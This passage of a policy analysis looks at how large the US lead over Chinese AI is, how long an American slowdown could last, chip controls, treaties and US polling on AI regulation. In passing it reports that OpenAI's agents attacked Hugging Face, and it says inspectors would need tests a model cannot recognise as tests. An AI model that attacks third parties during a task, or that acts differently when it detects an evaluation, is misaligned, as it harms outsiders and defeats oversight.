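The estimated lead depends heavily on the tests and on which American model counts as the match. The Decoder reports that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own report had rated V4 Pro roughly level with American models much newer than GPT-5. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matches V4 Pro to a model only 2.2 months older.

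Public tests probably understate how far behind the followers are, because developers can train on the questions or similar ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post, compared open-weight models with closed ones on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones.

Researchers also disagree about whether the gap is narrowing. Britain's AISI put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier this summer, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. CAISI thought the gap was widening. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that it could reach nine months as the United States tightened restrictions on chips and copying.

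Other measures give the gap as a percentage of test scores. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap at about 3 percent in October. A small percentage can still mean many months. If the leader scores 97 on a test and the follower 94, and the best scores have been rising by half a point a month, the follower is six months behind.

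Amodei estimated in his September essay that a dangerous swarm of AI agents could appear in six to twelve months. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, estimated the American lead at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. That fits Epoch's average. If Amodei's and Epoch's estimates are both right, American models would reach the dangerous level between March and September 2027, and Chinese models between October 2027 and April 2028.

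### Spending a nine-month lead

Suppose the United States leads by nine months, a rule delays each American generation by three months, and Chinese developers keep their old pace. The lead falls to six months after the first delayed generation, to three after the second and to nothing after the third:

generations until the lead is gone = lead ÷ delay per generation = 9 ÷ 3 = 3

If generations normally come six months apart and the slowdown stretches that to nine, a nine-month lead would last 27 months against a rival that keeps the normal pace. Epoch's seven-month lead would last 21 months.

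On these assumptions, an American slowdown can delay a dangerous capability by no more than the American lead, because Chinese developers would reach that capability first if the slowdown lasted longer. A seven-month lead is shorter than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to gain.

But China's progress depends partly on American progress. Many Chinese developers use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. They also learn from published American research and buy training materials more cheaply once American companies have finished with them. If American companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to copy. The table shows how long a nine-month lead lasts if each three-month American delay also delays Chinese developers by part of that time.

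| Share of the delay that also slows Chinese developers | Lead lost per generation | Generations until the lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 months | 3 |
| One-third | 2 months | 4.5 |
| Half | 1.5 months | 6 |
| Two-thirds | 1 month | 9 |
| All | None | The lead never runs out |

Nobody has measured that share, but ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers some evidence. It cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should give the American companies a lead of about 13 months, but the institute thinks Chinese companies close about half of that gap through distillation.

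If that is right, China would be about 13 months behind an America that had not slowed down, provided it had nobody to copy. American companies could fall that far behind their original schedule before China passed them, which is slightly more than four three-month delays. The 13-month figure is generous because Chinese companies would keep what they had already copied. The estimate of what distillation is worth also rests on little data.

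The effect on the lead also depends on the kind of slowdown. If American companies finished models at the usual pace but released them six months later, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen. Limits on computing power or automated research would use up some of the lead, though probably not all of it. A rule that only delays release would therefore reduce the national lead least, but it would not cover internal use.

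According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding its models' full reasoning, along with other defences, has cut by 90 to 99 percent the data that distillers collect to copy those models, though it expects attackers to find ways round the defences. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow, but Chinese progress would depend less on American progress, so an American slowdown would do less to slow China.

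### Computing power as a reserve

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Avi Parrack, 2026) argues that the length of a lead matters less than the chips behind it. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times China's AI computing power, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Extra chips speed up research less than proportionally, so he estimates that the American company would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both had equally capable models. After using up its lead on safety, the American company could still match the Chinese company's pace with about 29 percent of its own chips (1 ÷ 3.5).

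Parrack adds that haste causes its own delays. OpenAI has had to pause training and cancel a release over safety problems, so a steadier pace might lose little time.

His argument is weaker if the Chinese government pools its companies' chips or if export controls fail. Theft is a bigger problem, because a spy who stole a model's trained parameters could erase much of the lead at once. A slowdown would give companies time to improve their security, but they would have to use it for that.

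### Washington and Beijing

President Trump argues for speed because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). He called the September appeals for a slowdown part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Sacks concluded from his estimate of a six-to-nine-month lead that "every month counts".

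The Trump administration has not always acted as if every month of its lead over China counted. It has kept its controls on the most advanced chips but has been willing to sell China Nvidia's H200, which Beijing has avoided to build up its own chip industry, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The argument that the lead is too short to allow a slowdown for safety would also count against these sales.

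China rejected Amodei's proposal too. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that a foreign ministry spokesman criticised "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and that the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay further proof that America wants technological hegemony. The complaint is partly fair, since Amodei asks China to cooperate and Washington to cut off China's chip supply. But Beijing objected mainly to those restrictions, and Xi Jinping said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

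On September 25, at the end of Xi's visit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next round due by November. According to the Vietnamese newspaper An ninh Thủ đô, they did not explain what counts as an incident or which agencies would use the channel. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a Chinese company in July instead of Hugging Face, Beijing might have taken it for a deliberate American operation. But the agreement does not limit the pace of AI development, and Trump said the next day that the United States would not slow down.

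### Chip controls first or a treaty first

Amodei would use export controls to make up for the time lost to a slowdown. In November he asked Congress to pass three chip bills (the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act) as part of the annual defence bill, according to the Greek outlet Infocom. He also wants to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips in foreign data centres. Enforcing these controls is risky because China can retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need.

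Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulation. Congress could reduce that danger by writing a threshold into the law, such as a rule that the slowdown eases if the measured gap falls below four months. The rule's effect would then depend heavily on the test used to measure the gap.

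Others think a national slowdown is the wrong place to start. Amadori, writing on LessWrong, argues that only worldwide limits on developing powerful AI would work, since a coalition of democracies racing for the lead would still have to cut corners. An earlier plan from the AI Futures Project also put international agreement first. But Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), from the same group, now think it may be better to start with a US slowdown. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that this is partly because slower American companies would give Chinese ones less to copy or steal.

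A treaty would be hard to verify. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not reliably detect them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Amodei therefore proposes starting with narrow agreements, such as a ban on certain dangerous uses, and considers a broad limit on pace much harder.

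The same article describes a mathematical model of a two-country race in which the leader pauses and the follower sprints. The follower stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought, but cutting its chip supply does not have the same effect. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that sharing evidence about incidents could help a treaty more than its low cost implies. A treaty would also need an authority in each country that could inspect companies and stop a training run, so a commission could help a country prepare for one.

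### Work that moves elsewhere

A slowdown can also shift AI development to companies in the same country that it doesn't cover. If a law slowed only the largest developers by three months per generation, a smaller rival four months behind would catch up after just over one generation. Researchers impatient with the rules could join it. Congress could limit this by basing a company's duties on what its models can do as well as on its revenue.

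Customers can also switch to Chinese models. Chinese open models made up 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face last year, Kumari reports, and companies including Airbnb and Siemens have experimented with them. A commission that licensed only American developers would not stop an American company from running a Chinese model on its own computers.

Moving frontier training abroad would be harder because the United States has about 74 percent of the world's computing power, according to a White House count that Kumari cites. American export law also covers advanced chips, and the Commerce Department showed in June that it would try to apply that law to models.

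The European Union provides little evidence about relocation. Its AI Act covers models sold there wherever the developer trained them, so a company can avoid the act by no longer selling in Europe but not by moving its laboratory. In 2024 Meta withheld in Europe its new models that handle images as well as text, though its main complaint was about data-protection law. European officials have been able to enforce the act's rules on advanced models only since August 2026, which is too recent to show whether companies will leave.

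### What the gap leaves out

Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead. An unreleased Chinese model would shorten the true lead, and outsiders would have no test scores for it.

Test scores are also a poor measure of military strength. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that China's military and security agencies have long sought to use AI for attack and defence. He also said that Chinese policymakers are less interested in human-level AI than in spreading AI through factories, hospitals and government. A country could be seven months behind on Epoch's index and still get more use out of its models than the leader does.

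The value of a lead depends on the capability. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would lead to military domination, and thinks Amodei asserts that it would more than he demonstrates it. A few months can matter a great deal in hacking, as the results on AISI's simulated networks showed. A country that had the best hacking model to itself for seven months could break into many networks before its rivals could do the same. A seven-month lead in designing medicines would mostly mean that patients elsewhere got new medicines a little later.

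## What the public and AI researchers say in surveys

Most Americans say in polls that AI is moving too fast and that they would accept slower progress in exchange for safety rules. President Trump, by contrast, argues that the United States must not slow AI down. Fewer polls cover who should write the safety rules, and the main ones do not cover whether people would accept higher prices or delayed products.

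### How many people think AI is moving too fast

In a poll published in October by the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. The poll found that 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In February, 63 percent chose "too quickly" in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), while 2 percent chose "too slowly" and 16 percent were not sure.

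About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans. The gap was much smaller in a YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May, with 71 percent of Democrats and 66 percent of Republicans. In September, Trump attacked the calls for a slowdown, and some Republicans may have followed him, but the two pollsters also used different samples and questions.

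Question wording changes the results a great deal. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that recruited people at random. In Pew's June survey of 3,488 adults, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about AI, 9 percent were more excited than concerned, and 37 percent chose the middle answer. Quinnipiac University's March survey asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, and 34 percent said more good. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

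Roser left out opt-in panels, which anyone can join. In one opt-in poll, 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3 percent agreed.

Opt-in polls may also misjudge young people's views of AI. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reported that 41 percent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73 percent of those 65 and older. The institute, which favours a cautious approach to AI, used opt-in panels. Later that month, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) put concern among adults under 30 at 55 percent, about the same as among people over 65. Part of the difference could be because the institute surveyed only likely voters. But many of the most detailed questions about AI policy are put to opt-in panels, so small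 differences in their results deserve little weight.

### Danger and regulation

In a September poll of 1,202 American adults, 73 percent said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Roughly half of that 73 percent were only "somewhat" concerned, and people can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely. Asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

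The most careful survey on regulation is *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center. In June and July, 68 percent of 1,320 adults said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 22 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much. In the spring, 65 percent had said "too little", a difference that chance could explain. In the summer, 80 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of independents and 58 percent of Republicans gave that answer. Some of the Democrats were probably judging the Trump administration as much as AI policy. The Republican figure matters more for legislation, because Democrats would need Republican votes in Congress to override a veto.

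### When caution has a price

It is easy to support safety when a survey question mentions no drawback, so Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* describes a choice between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. The AI Policy Institute asked whether government review of the most capable models should be required or voluntary. Politico asked whether to pause AI development or continue it, according to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026).

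| Poll | Respondents | For more caution | For speed or lighter rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University, September 2026 | 1,202 adults | 86% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | 1,001 registered voters | about 80% | about 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | 65% | 22% |
| Politico, September 2026, via Blaze Media | 2,064 adults | 48% | 31% |

The cautious side won each time, but its share fell by almost half between the mildest proposal and the most drastic one.

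Mentioning China reduces support for caution without reversing it. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority of the 2,702 registered voters surveyed in April by the polling firm Change Research preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 percent after respondents considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, while 50 percent still preferred limits.

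In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China, a goal compatible with slowing down only while the United States stays ahead.

Support for a pause depends heavily on the other answers a poll offers. It was 64 percent in a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superhuman AI, and 48 percent in Politico's. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

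In a single AI Policy Institute survey, support for a ban depended on the alternative offered. Respondents preferred a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. A politician could give opposite impressions of what voters want by accurately quoting one result or the other. Together, the results fit support for a slower pace with binding rules better than support for the ban on superintelligence that some members of Congress propose.

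None of these questions mentions a downside that respondents would feel directly, such as a more expensive subscription or a delayed medicine. Slower development and a stronger China are more distant concerns. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57 percent expected AI to be good for medical research and 16 percent expected it to be bad, by far the most favourable result among 13 areas. A slowdown could delay that benefit, and support might fall if a question mentioned the delay. Polls also cannot show whether a commission would work. That depends partly on whether inspectors can write a test that a model won't recognise as a test, which the 86 percent who back independent standards have no way of knowing.

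### Who should do the regulating

In a July 2023 AI Policy Institute poll of 1,001 voters, 56 percent favoured a federal agency to regulate AI and 14 percent opposed it, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Nearly a third had no firm view, and the question described the agency only in outline. In the institute's June 2026 poll, about two-thirds of both Democrats and Republicans would authorise the federal AI testing office, and voters preferred a formal review "like new drugs" to a light touch by 68 to 20 percent. Voters who support a review may not support a body that can revoke a company's charter or limit the industry's pace.

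When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, 28 percent chose the tech industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation. An independent commission was not one of the options, so the poll did not measure how many people would have preferred one.

Poll results differ on whether Americans want federal or state rules. In Annenberg's spring survey, 52 percent said the federal government should take the lead, 15 percent said the states and 33 percent were not sure. But Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, cites a poll in which voters trusted the states over the federal government by more than three to one. Both results could be accurate, because someone can want a single national law and doubt that the current government would write a good one.

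Majorities of every age group and education level shared that doubt, though Republicans were divided, according to CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and few people thought either party had an advantage on the issue. When the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts, only 5 percent expected regulators and courts to keep up with AI.

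Americans trust the companies even less. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This helps explain why people want the government to make rules even though they have doubts about it. An independent commission might once have appealed to people who distrust politicians, but the Supreme Court's June ruling makes it harder to shield one from the president.

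### Less worry in other countries

Americans are unusually negative about AI. In a Gallup and Microsoft survey of 37 countries, negative feelings outweighed positive ones only in the United States, Egypt and Palestine, according to *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026). In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, 35 percent of Americans called AI's present effect on society negative, 10 percent called it positive, and most called it mixed. A 32-country Ipsos survey this year found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America.

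Confidence in government differs even more across countries. In a KPMG study that Axios reported in 2023, 86 percent of people in China and 70 percent in India were confident that their government could regulate AI, compared with 49 percent in the United States and 45 percent in Britain. People in China may not feel free to criticise their government to a pollster. Even so, an American president seeking a worldwide slowdown would have to persuade governments that face less public pressure to agree.

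### Worried people who use AI every day

Critics of these polls argue that people would use AI less if they were deeply concerned about it, but they keep using it. According to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of American adults who used AI daily in their personal lives rose from 14 to 21 percent between April and November 2025, and the share who never used it fell from 51 to 38 percent.

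Annenberg's summer survey separated people by how often they had used AI in the past month. Among heavy users, 63 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 70 percent of light users and 71 percent of non-users. The eight-point gap between heavy users and non-users is small enough to be due to chance. Use is much more strongly linked to people's expectations. Heavy users split evenly, 29 percent to 29 percent, on whether AI would be good or bad for the country, while non-users expected harm by 54 to 9 percent. Many people who like AI therefore still want more regulation. Gallup's researchers say nobody knows whether using AI makes people less worried or less worried people use it more.

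The critics' argument also assumes that people can protect themselves by giving up AI, but people who delete their chatbots are still exposed to what others do with it. Everyday use may still limit which restrictions voters will tolerate. An order withdrawing a popular model would take away something customers already use, as Anthropic's users found in June, while a waiting period would not.

### What AI researchers think

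The newest large survey of AI researchers is *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from University College London. The researchers invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4 percent of the invitations. The stated response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the survey. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to answer. The answers date from June and July 2024, two years before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

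The researchers were more optimistic than the public. Nine percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28 percent in a 2023 survey of the British public. Fifty-one percent thought that artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work, was inevitable. Researchers who thought so were much more likely than the others to agree that AI should develop as quickly as possible.

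Many of the researchers wanted limits on companies, though the survey did not ask about a licence or a commission. Two-thirds said the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects, and a majority thought the technology industry had too much influence over research priorities. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a Pew survey of 1,013 AI experts, who were more optimistic than the public but also wanted more regulation.

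When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing worried them most, about 3 percent named existential risk and 11 percent named malicious use. Opponents of a slowdown can fairly cite this as evidence that fear of extinction does not dominate the field. But the question did not measure how much researchers worried about anything besides their top concern. A researcher who saw a 5 percent chance of extinction and a near certainty of online fraud might well have named fraud.

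*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an older survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, asked directly about extinction. In October 2023 it collected forecasts from 2,778 researchers, who disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey's framing because it treated researchers as if they could predict the future. AI Impacts, which led the survey, also published the argument for deliberately slowing AI, so it has a view on the question.

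Neither survey is good evidence of opinion inside the companies a commission would regulate. In the 2024 sample, 77 percent worked at universities or research organisations, and the other 23 percent included government staff as well as people in industry.
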